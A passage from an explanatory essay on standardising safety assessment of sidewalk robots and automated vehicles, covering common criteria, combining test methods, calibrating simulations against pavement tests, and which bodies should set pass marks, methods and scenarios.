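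This is a good argument against using the same number of runs for every machine, but a weaker one against a common criterion. A pedestrian has the same interest in not being hit by a wheeled robot as by a legged one. Assessors can require the same minimum gap for both, while doing more runs with the robot whose behaviour varies more and allowing a longer stopping distance for the one that brakes badly. But robots that do different jobs, like the library robot and the litter picker in the study by Memmesheimer and colleagues, need some measures of their own.

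Finally, a single method can miss faults that another would find. Suppose a simulation and a pavement test each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 4% of faults escape both. Running the same simulation in two laboratories would still let up to 20% escape, however well the laboratories agree. In practice, misses are seldom independent, so a second method usually helps less than this, but the benefit is still a reason to keep more than one, as the UN rules on automated driving do.

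### One test or a common way of reporting

Full standardisation would give every assessor the same criterion, measure, pass mark and scenarios. A weaker aim is to let assessors choose their methods but make them report the same ten items and calibrate the methods against each other. To calibrate a simulation, the assessor runs some of the scenarios both in the simulator and on a real pavement. Suppose the simulated gaps are 8 cm larger on average, and the difference varies with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A cautious assessor would then accept a simulated gap only if it was at least

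$$0.50+0.08+2\times0.05=0.68\ \text{m}$$

The pavement test needs only 0.52 m, so a maker who saves money by using simulation has to leave a larger margin. The calibration holds only for conditions that both methods covered, so a comparison on dry pavements would not justify simulated tests on ice.

Regulators of automated driving have mostly chosen the weaker aim of requiring the same kinds of evidence from every maker, rather than the same test. The 2026 rules take this approach, although UN News describes them as setting "a shared method for validating vehicles". If each maker checks its simulator only against its own vehicles, a gap of 0.6 m in one safety case could mean something different from 0.6 m in another. Shared anchor scenarios would make such results easier to compare while letting everyone keep their own methods.

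Whether a fixed test or common reporting is better depends on the duty. A fixed test is worth its drawbacks for distance to pedestrians, contact force and emergency stops, which involve physical quantities. Duties such as preserving a patient's dignity have no agreed measure, so a fixed test for them would mostly standardize one committee's guess. Common reporting is more honest for these duties until assessors can show that they agree.

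### Who could set each part

The body that writes the test need not choose how much risk is acceptable.

| Part of the protocol | Who could set it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty and pass mark | Legislator or regulator | May lack the data to choose a number |
| Criterion, measure, test method and report format | Standards body such as ISO or IEEE | Slow, and depends on volunteers |
| Scenarios, anchor cases and round robin | Research consortium | Funding ends |
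| Verdict on a particular robot | Independent laboratory | Depends on fees from makers |

The regulator should set the pass mark, because the pass mark determines how close a robot may come to people who never agreed to share the pavement with it. Winfield and Studley distinguish five types of technical standard, and the protocol needs at least two of them: a specification, which sets requirements, and a test method, which produces a result. Researchers can publish a benchmark much sooner than a standard, because a benchmark doesn't need the same formal review and approval. They could reasonably try out a test as a benchmark first, and a standards body could adopt it after a successful round robin.

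Consortia are well placed to run the trials, since their members already have different robots and laboratories. From April 2021 to April 2024, the French project PRISSMA, for which Régnier and colleagues wrote, brought together public research institutes, test organisations and a company to prototype a platform for approving autonomous vehicles. Anchor cases have to outlast a three-year grant, so a permanent institution, such as a national measurement institute, would be better suited to maintaining them. Companies like Wybe Labs can propose task profiles too, but a company that sells tools for a scheme should not also decide which robots pass.
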